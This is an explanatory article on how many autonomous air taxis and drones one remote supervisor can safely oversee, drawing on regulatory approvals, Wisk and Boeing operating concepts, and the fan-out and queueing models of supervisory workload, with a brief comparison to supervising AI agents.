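# How many autonomous air taxis can one person supervise, and do the same limits apply to AI agents?

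## What does a remote supervisor of air taxis do?

An air taxi is a small electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically and carries a few passengers across a city or out to an airport. Most companies building them plan to seat a pilot on board. A few want the aircraft to fly itself while a person on the ground, the remote supervisor, watches it and steps in when needed. These companies want one supervisor to handle several aircraft, whereas a single airliner has two pilots. It is still unsettled how many aircraft one person can safely supervise, and people who oversee AI software that works largely on its own now face the same question.

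Engineers write the supervisory ratio with the people first, so an airliner with two pilots is 2:1 and one person supervising three aircraft is 1:3. When a team shares a fleet, they call it m:N operations, which the air taxi developer Wisk describes in *Removing Barriers for Safe Multi-Vehicle Operations* as a few operators (m) overseeing many vehicles (N). Four supervisors who share twelve aircraft have the same ratio as four people with three each, but they can pass aircraft to one another. If an emergency on one aircraft takes up one supervisor's whole attention, the other three have to cover the remaining eleven, and two of them will have four aircraft each. A centre with a hard limit of three aircraft per person therefore has to keep a spare supervisor available.

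### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of operating it by hand. An early example is from the 1960s, when Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, was studying how a person on Earth might operate a robot arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, and operators who tried to steer with that sort of delay moved the arm a little, waited to see the result, then moved it again. In *Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed giving a goal to a computer at the far end and letting it make the quick corrections itself. Sheridan later split the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened.

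A person and a computer can share control in many ways between steering by hand and merely watching. In a 1978 study of undersea robots, Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. About halfway up, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person agrees. One level higher, it acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person.

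Remote operators' work ranges from flying an aircraft by hand to monitoring an automated flight. Crews of the early American Predator drones flew them from the ground with stick and pedals, even during landings, which left no attention for a second aircraft. In 2026 Joby Aviation sent an automated Cessna Caravan across the United States with an operator monitoring from the ground. According to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), Joby reported that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing.

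### Wisk's Gen 6

Wisk designed its air taxi to be highly automated from the start. The Gen 6 has four passenger seats and, as Aerospace America reported, no cockpit or space for a pilot. Wisk (2023) lists a speed of 110 to 120 knots and a range of 90 miles with reserves. The company wants each supervisor on the ground, whom it calls a Multi-Vehicle Supervisor, to look after three aircraft.

Wisk has changed its idea of the supervisor's job. Wisk and Skyports' *Concept of Operations* (2022) described the supervisor as a pilot in command who could "step in to remotely pilot the aircraft". Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which Boeing wrote with Wisk, says the supervisor "will not function as a remote pilot". This makes it easier to imagine one person supervising three aircraft, since an emergency can't leave the supervisor busy flying one of them. It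 also means that a supervisor who sees an aircraft wobble cannot steady it.

How much the supervisor can intervene depends on the task. The software alone keeps the aircraft stable, and nobody on the ground can interrupt it. In an emergency, the software chooses from a fixed set of responses, such as which landing site to head for, and the supervisor can overrule its choice. Following the route is the most scripted task, a predictable sequence that a person starts and can stop.

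All of this depends on engineers having written down the options in advance. A learned agent, by contrast, is software that acts over many steps, and its behaviour comes largely from training rather than written rules. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, for example, it reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again, in a sequence that nobody specified in advance.

Gen 6 is not yet ready to carry passengers. According to AIN, as of December 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not granted type certification, its approval of a design, to any electric air taxi, with or without a pilot. Wisk has applied for it. The first Gen 6 flew on December 16, 2025, according to New Atlas, and a second followed in May 2026. At that point, Wisk still had to test the transition from hovering to flying on the wing (Wisk, 2026). AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous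 eVTOL Testing* (2026) describes a schedule for the company's test site at Hollister, California, that runs to early 2028.

The certification path that Wisk set out in 2023 covers the aircraft, the ground systems, and a new kind of approval for supervisors, as an alternative to the ordinary pilot rules. Archer Aviation, whose own Midnight air taxi has a pilot, completed its purchase of Wisk from Boeing on December 1 and is merging it into its air taxi and AI unit, according to AIN's *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid* (2026).

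### One flight, from departure to landing

Boeing has proposed a procedure for a normal flight, which has not yet been approved. First, a fleet manager, whose job resembles an airline dispatcher's, plans the route, timing, expected battery use and alternative landing sites, and files a flight plan with air traffic control. After the controllers approve the plan, the supervisor reviews it and accepts or rejects it. A supervisor who accepts the plan becomes legally responsible for the flight. The supervisor then uploads the plan to the aircraft, and ground staff load the passengers, finish their checks and tow the aircraft to the pad.

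When the aircraft is at the pad, the supervisor asks the controller for a clearance that covers take-off and the whole route, and gets permission to use the surface from the manager of the vertiport (the take-off and landing site). The supervisor then sends a signal authorising take-off, and the aircraft leaves by itself within its time window.

In cruise, the aircraft does nearly everything itself. It follows the route, checks that it has enough energy to reach an alternative landing site, and watches for other traffic. If a collision threatens, it manoeuvres without waiting for approval. The air traffic controller is responsible for keeping aircraft apart and can order a turn or a change of speed by voice. The supervisor receives the order and enters a new heading or altitude, much as a pilot sets an autopilot. Boeing expects such orders to be rare because the air taxis would keep to published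 routes laid out to avoid other traffic. It also suggests giving supervisors fewer aircraft while they are handling these orders. The rest of the time, the supervisor monitors a combined picture of traffic, weather and aircraft health, and asks the controller for a change if there seems to be a problem ahead.

People have more to do during the approach. The supervisor, the controller and the vertiport manager confirm that the landing slot is still open and that no unplanned traffic is coming. If the clearance does not arrive, the supervisor has to choose quickly between holding, arriving later and diverting, because a battery-powered aircraft cannot hover for long. If all is well, the supervisor makes a last system check and starts the landing. The aircraft touches down and switches off its own motors. The supervisor confirms the shutdown with ground staff, and air traffic control closes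 the flight plan. After the final report, the supervisor disconnects the radio link and is no longer responsible for the aircraft.

If that link fails in flight, the supervisor can no longer override anything. The aircraft keeps following its last clearance and transmits 7400, the transponder code for a lost link, while the supervisor contacts the controller by other means.

The human work is therefore concentrated at the start and end of each flight, which lasts half an hour or less in Boeing's plan. A supervisor who always had three aircraft in the air on 20-minute trips would oversee nine take-offs and nine landings an hour, or one event every three minutes and 20 seconds on average. Real schedules would leave gaps for charging and boarding, but three air taxis would still keep a supervisor busier than three long-haul aircraft in mid-ocean.

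### Why the ratio matters

The commercial argument for having one person supervise several air taxis is that each aircraft carries few passengers to share the cost of a pilot. An airliner with two pilots and 180 passengers has one pilot for every 90 passengers, while a four-passenger air taxi with its own pilot has one for every four. If one person supervises three air taxis (a 1:3 ratio), there is one supervisor for every 12 passengers, still more than seven times the airliner's staffing per passenger. These figures help explain why Wisk considers 1:3 essential to an affordable service, as Weitering (2026) reported in *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous Flight*.

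The savings shrink quickly beyond 1:3, though. Moving from one person per aircraft to 1:3 removes two thirds of the cost of the person in charge, but doubling the load again to 1:6 removes only another sixth of the original cost. The operations centre also still has to pay fleet managers and the staff who talk to passengers when the ratio rises. Boeing nonetheless expects supervisors to have more than three aircraft each in the 2030s, once automated systems take over much of the traffic management.

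The ratio of supervisors to aircraft affects safety because it determines how much attention one person can give each aircraft and whether anyone is free when something goes wrong. Boeing would let supervisors hand off their other aircraft during an emergency. It treats 1:3 as an upper limit for the first years of service, with 1:1 or 1:2 where conditions require it. It also accepts that before one person supervises several aircraft, operators must show that this is at least as safe as piloted flight. Wisk and NASA tried 1:3 in a July 2026 simulation, an early step towards such evidence.

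### Why controllers are a poor comparison

A remote supervisor is responsible for handling any problem on an air taxi, and nobody on board can take over. Three air taxis per supervisor can seem too cautious compared with air traffic control, where one controller often handles a dozen aircraft or more at once. But each of those aircraft has its own pilot, who deals with an engine failure or a collapsed passenger while the controller keeps other traffic clear. If the controller is slow to answer, the pilot goes on flying and can still look out of the window.

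The controller also manages a block of airspace rather than a set of aircraft. Everything in the block shares the same map and weather, and usually the same radio frequency. When an aircraft crosses the boundary, the next controller takes over, and when the block gets too full, control-room supervisors can split it or slow the incoming traffic. An air taxi supervisor keeps the same aircraft from take-off to landing, wherever they go. Three of them may be in three different blocks, under three controllers. Boeing admits that more than one controller could give the same supervisor instructions at once. Its suggested remedies include a single button that acknowledges and carries out an instruction, and a rule that each supervisor works within one controller's block and hands aircraft over at the edge. The second remedy would make the supervisor's job much more like the controller's, but would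 add handovers to a flight that lasts half an hour at most.

### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is one of two measures that dominate research on how many aircraft a person can handle. It consists of knowing what is happening, what that means and what will probably happen next, a division that the engineer Mica Endsley made standard in 1995. A supervisor might see that a battery is at 40 per cent, understand that a headwind is draining it faster than planned, and foresee that the aircraft will arrive without its reserve. Researchers often test situation awareness by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the participant questions, such as which aircraft will land first.

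Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Sandra Hart of NASA and Lowell Staveland published the most widely used scale, the NASA Task Load Index, in 1988. After a task the participant rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly he or she thinks the task went. In the full version the participant also goes through all fifteen pairs of these and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times an item wins becomes its weight, and the score is

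workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

A supervisor might rate mental demand 70 (weight 5), time pressure 60 (weight 4), effort 50 (weight 3), performance 30 (weight 2), frustration 40 (weight 1) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted ratings add up to 840, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 56. There is no agreed threshold for a safe score, so the index works best for comparing conditions, such as supervising two aircraft and supervising three.

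The Bedford scale, which British researchers developed with test pilots, rates more directly whether a workload is acceptable. The pilot answers up to three questions in order: was it possible to complete the task, was the workload tolerable, and was it satisfactory without reduction? The answers lead to a score from 1, where the workload was insignificant, to 10, where the pilot had to abandon the task. The scores differ mostly in how much spare capacity the pilot has. Around the middle of the scale, the pilot can do the job but cannot give enough attention to an extra task, which for a supervisor might be another aircraft.

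Wisk uses both scales. Its *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* also describes recording errors, reaction times, heart rate variability and eye movements in the company's simulator. Boeing says that "people are poor at simple monitoring functions", and has software compare each aircraft's progress with its plan and alert the supervisor to a deviation. A person waiting for alerts may have very little to do and a poor grasp of what the aircraft are doing, which makes it harder to handle an automation surprise, when the automation does something its operator did not expect. Workload ratings alone can miss this problem completely, because a supervisor who never noticed a draining battery could truthfully report a comfortable workload.

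## What ratios do regulators and operators accept today?

In the United States, one person may oversee as many as 100 small drones at once, with nobody on board. The FAA has not approved a ratio for pilotless air taxis. China has certified operators to carry passengers in a pilotless two-seat aircraft, at first only for sightseeing and tourism. The high drone ratios are easier to understand alongside the conditions that regulators attached to them.

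### Small drones in the United States

The FAA lets each person operate only one drone at a time unless they get a waiver by showing that they can operate several safely. It set this limit in 2016 when it wrote Part 107, its rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg), and described a crew member's duties as a "concentration-intensive activity," according to Rupprecht Law.

Some approvals go only a little further. In March 2024, the FAA let one person fly up to three farm drones at once, including at night, as long as the drones stayed within the pilot's sight, according to NAAA's *UAS "Advanced Operations" Exemptions* (2024). *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, which Player and Stoltz wrote for the manufacturer Skydio, reports that the Las Vegas police got permission in September 2025 for one pilot to oversee up to four Skydio X10 drones, and that the New York Power Authority got a similar approval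 in January 2026.

Delivery companies have much higher limits because their drones need much less from a person. At Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, software plans each route, checks the aircraft's health and flags problems, and an ordinary flight needs no human action. The pilot watches a whole service area instead of a particular drone.

Wing's limit on drones per pilot depends on which rules apply to the flight. Raju (2026), in *Wing Drone Delivery*, gives limits of 32 under Part 135 (the American rules for air carriers), 100 under Part 107, and 50 in Australia. Under Part 135, a Wing pilot may also cover no more than six "nests", the sites where the drones are based. The Part 135 limits matter most for paid deliveries in the United States, because a company needs an air carrier certificate, as well as an exemption or waiver, to deliver parcels beyond the pilot's sight, according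 to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*.

The 1:100 ratio comes from an FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), which runs from September 2025 to September 2029, and its conditions make the ratio less impressive than it looks. Wing may not carry other people's goods for payment when the drone is beyond the pilot's sight. It must also post enough visual observers, people who watch the sky and warn the pilot, to cover at least two miles around each drone in flight. If ten observers helped one pilot with 100 drones, the actual ratio would be 11 people to 100 aircraft.

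The FAA allowed Wing 50 drones per pilot for three months, from May to August 2025. The *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) limited flights to places closed to everyone except participants. It also required the drones to stop at set points on their route until someone confirmed by eye that they were in position.

Both Wing waivers rely mostly on the machines for safety. A failure in one drone must not affect any other, and each drone needs an independent system that can end its flight safely if the control system fails. The ground station must alert the pilot when a drone loses its link, leaves its permitted area or starts to perform badly. The FAA was judging the whole operation when it said that Wing has "established adequate mitigations" for the risks. That does not mean that one person can follow 100 drones, and Wing does not expect its pilots to.

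Zipline, another delivery company, also has very different ratios for different operations. An FAA *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), valid from January 2025 to September 2028, allows one Zipline pilot to operate up to six drones in the same operating area, but does not lift the requirement to keep them in sight. Zipline (2026) also lists a ratio of 1:100 among its "key enabling approvals", without naming the document that grants it. Both figures could be correct, since a company can hold several approvals at once, as Wing does.

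### Part 108

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a standing rule that would replace many of these individual permissions for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the drones would fly no higher than 400 feet and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg), including their load. They could deliver parcels, spray crops, survey land or help the emergency services. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), they could not carry passengers. Part 108 would therefore not give Wisk a route to 1:3.

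Companies with larger or riskier operations would have to fill two positions. The operations supervisor would be a manager responsible for overall safety and staff training. The flight coordinator would watch the flights and step in when necessary, a role much closer to that of an air taxi's remote supervisor. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA's reason, quoted in FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, is that the industry increasingly relies on technology "rather than human interaction or intervention" for safety.

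The proposal contains no general ratio. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) explains that it would bar a company from giving a coordinator more drones than he or she can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The emergency requirement could matter most. A coordinator might manage 50 drones on a quiet afternoon but only ten when a storm forces them all to turn back. The company would then have to keep to ten, unless software or colleagues could handle the other 40.

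Under its draft rule, the FAA would assess plans for one person to fly several drones case by case. A company delivering parcels under the simpler of two kinds of authorisation could have up to 100 active aircraft, but that cap applies to the company's whole fleet, not to each supervisor. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* interprets the draft as still limiting one supervisor to one drone in some situations. The FAA's own summary doesn't mention this limit, and the final rule will have to clarify whether it applies.

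Part 108 would also move responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. Nagle (2025), in *A rule for the future*, welcomes this on behalf of Wing, which stands to gain from it. Boeing's plan for air taxis instead leaves legal responsibility with the supervisor, who would then have a personal reason to refuse a fourth aircraft.

The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026, but the text was not public, according to Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026). The rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the legal deadline, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

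### Passengers in China

EHang's EH216-S is a small electric aircraft with 16 rotors, two passenger seats and no pilot. China's civil aviation regulator, CAAC, approved the design on October 12, 2023, according to its *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023). The approval covers the aircraft, its ground control station and the data link between them. No existing airworthiness standards fitted such an aircraft, so the regulator wrote special conditions for it. These include requirements for the link, the ground station and the remote crew's displays and controls, according to a working paper at ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency.

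A certified aircraft still needs a certified operator. On March 28, 2025, the regulator granted the first two operating certificates, one to EHang's subsidiary in Guangdong and one to its joint venture in Hefei. AIN's *EHang Earns World’s First eVTOL Air Operator Certificate* (2025) reported that the first commercial flights were limited to sightseeing and tourism. Huanqiu's *空中的士”飞入现实(探访)* describes a demonstration in Hefei in which the aircraft took off, flew a circuit and landed where it had started. A trip like that is easier to supervise than a flight across a city, because the ground staff can see the landing site throughout and don't have to coordinate with a second vertiport.

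Huanqiu also lists the general conditions for organisations that fly civil drones in China. They need a management structure, suitable managers, qualified controllers, safe aircraft and facilities, and working procedures that they can keep following. Commercial operators must also be for-profit companies. China has accepted passengers with no pilot on board, but these conditions set no number of aircraft per controller, so they do not support 1:3 or any other ratio.

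### Airliners with fewer pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of a much smaller change than the one Wisk wants. Aircraft manufacturers had suggested that two airline pilots could handle take-off and landing together, then take turns during the cruise so that one flew alone while the other rested. A long flight that now needs three or four pilots might then need only two. The study examined whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit throughout.

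The study, completed in 2025, concluded that this could not be sufficiently shown with today's cockpits. A pilot flying alone could fall ill or fall asleep with nobody there to notice. The resting pilot might be needed in an emergency and would be groggy for the first few minutes after waking. Nobody would check the lone pilot's work for mistakes, and a visit to the toilet would leave the controls unattended.

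Some of these problems are easier to solve on the ground. A colleague in the operations centre can take over from a supervisor who is ill or needs a break, and nobody has to sleep there between tasks. The missing cross-check is harder to replace. If an airline pilot enters the wrong altitude, the other pilot may catch it, but a supervisor with three air taxis would rely on software or on a colleague who is also supervising three aircraft. Still, EASA's conclusion concerned cockpits built for two people, so it does not rule out a system designed from the start for remote supervision.

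### International standards

ICAO sets the minimum standards for flights between countries. From late 2026, a new part of its rules on aircraft operations applies to remotely piloted aircraft that fly internationally. For each flight, the operator designates a remote pilot in command, who is responsible for the flight's safety. That definition alone does not determine how many flights one person may command at once.

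ICAO's 2015 manual on remotely piloted aircraft is clearer about the reverse case, in which several ground stations share one aircraft. On a long flight, one station can hand the aircraft over to another, but only one may be in control at any moment. An air taxi centre would need the same rule when supervisors pass aircraft to each other, or each could believe the other was responsible.

The standards will probably matter less than national rules for the first air taxis. Those flights would stay within one country, and Boeing says its supervisor would not be a remote pilot.

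### The Air Force's four Predators

The US Air Force tried to raise the ratio long before air taxi companies did. In the mid-2000s, it introduced a ground station from which one pilot could control up to four Predator drones. Each Predator still had its own sensor operator to run the cameras, so four aircraft needed five people instead of the usual eight. The ratio of pilots to aircraft was 1:4, but the total crew shrank by less than half.

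The arrangement worked well on long flights to and from the area of interest and during hours of uneventful circling, but poorly in combat. Following a moving vehicle or preparing a strike could take all of a pilot's attention, and then someone else had to look after the other three aircraft. The Air Force could not schedule its pilots around the quiet hours because it did not know in advance when they would end. The standard Predator crew remained one pilot and one sensor operator per aircraft.

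### Why parcel ratios do not carry over to passengers

A crash is far more serious with an air taxi than with a delivery drone, because the air taxi carries passengers and has much more kinetic energy (½mv²). According to Raju, Wing's drone weighs 5.3 kg and cruises at 104 km/h, which gives it about 2.2 kilojoules. It could still badly hurt someone on the ground. An air taxi weighing three tonnes, roughly as much as Archer's Midnight, would have about 4.8 megajoules at 110 knots, some 2,000 times as much as the drone.

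Size is only part of the explanation, though. The heaviest drones under Part 108 would weigh nearly as much as EHang's EH216-S, which weighs about 620 kg, but the proposal would bar them from carrying people.

A drone's flight is also much easier to end early than an air taxi's. Wing's drones must be able to come down safely within their operating area if the control system fails, and the FAA requires Zipline's to carry parachutes. An operator can use these systems at the first sign of trouble because it would lose only a drone and its delivery. The pilot then no longer has to attend to that drone in flight, whereas a supervisor who diverts an air taxi stays occupied until it lands.

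The airspace adds to the difference. Most delivery drones stay below 400 feet, where few piloted aircraft fly. In the shared system that Raju describes, drone companies' software automatically exchanges and adjusts planned routes, so nobody has to talk. One more drone may therefore add almost no work for the pilot on a normal day, whereas each additional air taxi requires its own communication with air traffic control.

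Drone companies have also had far more chances than air taxi companies to find faults in their systems. Zipline reports more than 2.3 million flights without an injury or death. If those flights were independent and equally risky, the true rate of flights that hurt someone would be below about 1.3 per million, with 95 per cent confidence. This is better evidence that the aircraft are safe than that a ratio of 1:100 is safe, because Zipline does not say how many of the flights took place at that ratio. No air taxi company has a comparable record. A fleet of 50 air taxis, each making 20 flights a day, would need more than six years to make as many flights.

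## How is the number of vehicles one person can supervise calculated?

The simplest method compares how long a vehicle can operate without help with how long a person needs to attend to it. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed it in the early 2000s for people directing several robots, and aviation researchers soon adopted it. A newer approach uses queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to estimate how long each vehicle would wait for attention. Two NASA researchers applied it to air taxis and estimated that one pilot could supervise six to ten, but they counted only the pilot's radio calls.

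### Fan-out

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person must then attend to the vehicle to bring it back to that level. Together they give the fan-out (FO), an estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle.

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the share of a person's time that a single robot takes up. If a robot needs attention for IT minutes and then runs alone for NT minutes, that share is

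IT ÷ (NT + IT).

A person has time for ten robots that each take up a tenth of it, so the fan-out is one divided by the share:

FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) explains the same formula by counting interactions. While one robot runs alone, the person can attend to others, and NT/IT is the number of interactions that fit into that time. If three fit, the person can handle four robots, the original and three others.

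Suppose an air taxi can fly for ten minutes before it needs a supervisor, and then needs one minute of attention. The fan-out is 10/1 + 1 = 11. The supervisor spends a minute on the first aircraft and a minute on each of the other ten, then gets back to the first just as its ten minutes run out. This schedule has no spare time, so if one interaction takes three minutes instead of one, every aircraft after it has to wait.

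Fan-out depends as much on the vehicles and their surroundings as on the person. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, had groups of eight people race to find targets in simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were moving on average. The average was 1.5 with robots that simply stopped at obstacles, 5.1 with robots that could plan a path around nearby obstacles, and 9.1 with those same robots in mazes with fewer obstacles. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots reduced fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. A faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner, which shortens its neglect time.

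Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it got stuck. This gave figures that were much too high, because people stepped in sooner. They redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it a nearer goal because they did not trust it with a distant one. An air taxi supervisor might do the same. If the aircraft can fly alone for ten minutes but the supervisor checks it after two, and each check takes a minute, the fan-out falls from 11 to 3.

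Interaction time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and entering a command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and remembering does too if the robots are all in different situations. An interaction time measured with two aircraft may therefore be too short for 11, which would make the fan-out calculated from it too high.

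The formula also assumes that all the vehicles are identical. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to the rest of the team. An air taxi on approach that needs attention every two minutes would fail this test if the supervisor also had three others in cruise that each needed a minute of attention. The test is strict, since the supervisor could return to the approaching aircraft before attending to the third one in cruise. But it can detect a conflict that doesn't show up in an average. If the three in cruise could each fly unattended for ten minutes, the average neglect time of the four would be eight minutes, which gives a fan-out of nine.

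### Correcting for time spent waiting

Even if the vehicles are identical, the basic formula holds only when they need help one at a time. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that it does not account for queues, or for an operator who sits idle while a vehicle needs help or attends to the wrong vehicle. People can switch quickly between tasks, but they solve complex problems one at a time, so a second vehicle in trouble has to wait.

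Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula by adding the waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1.

WT is the time a vehicle waits while the operator deals with another vehicle, plus the time lost because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. In the air taxi example, if each aircraft waits an average of a minute and a half before it gets its minute of attention, the fan-out is 10/(1 + 1.5) + 1 = 5, less than half the original 11.

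Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets. Each participant supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew their routes automatically, but the participant had to change the plans when targets or threats moved. An interaction took 82 seconds on average. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they had to queue and 264 seconds when the participant had not noticed a problem. Some participants forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, while others let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one.

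The correction lowered the estimated number of drones one person could handle by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software participants used. The drop was 36 per cent with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Another version recommended schedule changes to avoid busy periods, but participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

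These percentages are rough, because only three people used each version of the software and the simulation ran several times faster than real time. But unnoticed problems matter even if the exact figures are wrong. If an air taxi supervisor missed only one problem in ten, and took 264 seconds to notice it, the average wait would rise by 26 seconds, which alone would lower the fan-out in the example from 11 to about eight.

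However, the correction treats waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time. In the example with five aircraft, each one spends ten minutes alone, one and a half waiting, and one with the supervisor, for a cycle of 12.5 minutes. The supervisor works for five of those 12.5 minutes, or 40 per cent of the time. Whether the supervisor could take a sixth aircraft depends on how much longer the waits would become. The formula cannot predict this, because someone has to measure the waits before using it. Cummings and Mitchell intended the formula as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

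Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) concluded in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that neglect time and interaction time are useful but "not rich enough" to predict how a human-vehicle team behaves. They built a simulation that also covers how long operators take to choose a vehicle and which one they choose. Queueing theory, a simpler alternative, predicts how waits change as the fleet grows.

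### A queue of radio calls

*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) models one remote pilot who makes all the air traffic control calls for a group of air taxis. The aircraft fly between San Jose and the San Francisco ferry terminal, and a northbound flight needs seven calls. The pilot asks for permission to depart, to cross the airspace around two other airports and to land, and reports leaving three control zones.

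The model has two inputs. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of calls that fall due per second. The service time, s, is how long a call takes, usually from the moment the pilot presses the button to talk until he or she has read back the controller's answer. Multiplying them gives the utilisation, ρ, which is the share of working time in which the pilot is busy:

ρ = λ × s.

If calls arrive at random and vary in length in a particular way, the average time that a call waits before the pilot can start it is

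mean wait = s × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ).

With eight air taxis, about 140 calls are due each hour, or 0.039 per second. Each takes 14.2 seconds, so the pilot is busy 55 per cent of the time. The mean wait is 14.2 × 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 17 seconds.

Saephan and Sadler got the service times from 1,075 recorded calls in an earlier NASA trial with human pilots. For the arrival rates, they simulated 1,000 half-hour sessions for each fleet size from four to 12 aircraft. The aircraft started at random points on the route, and a call joined the queue whenever one passed a checkpoint. The table shows their results for five of the nine fleet sizes, with the arrival rates converted to calls per hour.

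| Air taxis | Calls per hour (approximate) | Seconds per call | Utilisation | Mean wait in seconds | Longest queue, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 14.7 | 0.28 | 6 | 1.4 calls |
| 6 | 105 | 14.4 | 0.42 | 10 | 2.1 calls |
| 8 | 140 | 14.2 | 0.55 | 17 | 2.9 calls |
| 10 | 175 | 14.0 | 0.68 | 30 | 3.9 calls |
| 12 | 210 | 13.8 | 0.80 | 56 | 5.3 calls |

Tripling the number of aircraft triples the number of calls but makes the average wait almost ten times as long, because the wait depends on the ratio of the pilot's busy time to free time. With four aircraft, the pilot is busy 28 per cent of the time and free 72 per cent, so the average wait is 0.4 times the length of a call. With 12, the pilot is busy 80 per cent of the time and free 20 per cent, so the average wait is four times the length of a call.

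Calls can wait even if the pilot has free time overall, because several may arrive together. With four aircraft, the pilot is free when most calls arrive, and a short queue clears before the next burst. With 12, the pilot is busy when four in five calls arrive, and new ones come in before the queue has cleared. Utilisation rises by about 6.5 percentage points with each extra aircraft, so it would reach 100 per cent at around 15. Beyond that, calls would arrive faster than the pilot could finish them, and the queue would keep growing.

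### The 40 and 70 per cent limits

The queue model predicts how busy a pilot will be. To decide how busy a pilot should be, Saephan and Sadler rely on earlier research which found that operators perform worse when their utilisation is below 40 per cent or above 70 per cent. Predicted utilisation is 42 per cent with six air taxis and 68 per cent with ten, so they set the workable range at six to ten. Five aircraft (35 per cent) would leave the pilot with too little to do, and 11 (74 per cent) would be too many.

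The upper limit is better supported. Saephan and Sadler take it from a book by the engineer William Rouse on models of human–machine interaction and from David Schmidt's 1978 study of air traffic controllers' workload, which also used queueing theory. They take the lower limit from a 2007 study by Cummings and Guerlain of how many autonomous vehicles an operator can handle. Cummings and Mitchell cite Rouse, Schmidt and the 2007 study for the 70 per cent upper limit, and do not mention a lower one.

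It is reasonable to expect some lower limit on utilisation, since bored operators can lose track of what their vehicles are doing. But utilisation measures only how much of the time someone is busy, so an hour of routine calls and an hour of difficult diversions could both come to 60 per cent. Saephan and Sadler accept that the limits may not apply to one pilot with several aircraft, and that the best range may differ between jobs.

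Wisk's plan for three aircraft per supervisor would fall below the lower limit. If the trend in the table continued downwards, radio calls would occupy a pilot supervising three air taxis for only about 22 per cent of the time. That figure excludes a supervisor's many other tasks, so a 1:3 ratio would not necessarily be too easy.

### Testing the six-to-ten range

The NASA result's most serious limitation is that it covers only radio calls. These are a sensible place to start because, in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations* (2025), NASA's working group on multi-aircraft operations, which includes companies and regulators, identified routine voice contact with controllers as a potential barrier. But a supervisor also has to review flight plans, watch the weather, check batteries and confirm landing slots. If this other work took up 20 per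 cent of the supervisor's time, seven aircraft would bring the total to 68 per cent and eight to 75 per cent, so the upper end of the range would fall from ten to seven.

The pilot in the model also needs no time to switch between calls, even when the next one concerns a different aircraft and control tower. Saephan and Sadler describe this as unrealistic and suggest adding a delay. If the pilot needed five extra seconds for each call, the workable range would shrink to between five and seven aircraft. With 12 aircraft, the work would take 109 per cent of the available time, so the pilot could never catch up.

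Some other simplifications make the job look harder than it would be. The simulation generates a new departure request for each air taxi as soon as it lands, with no time for charging or boarding. Boeing's plan would also need fewer radio calls, since a single clearance would cover take-off and the whole route. A company following this plan might be able to give one person more aircraft before the radio became a problem.

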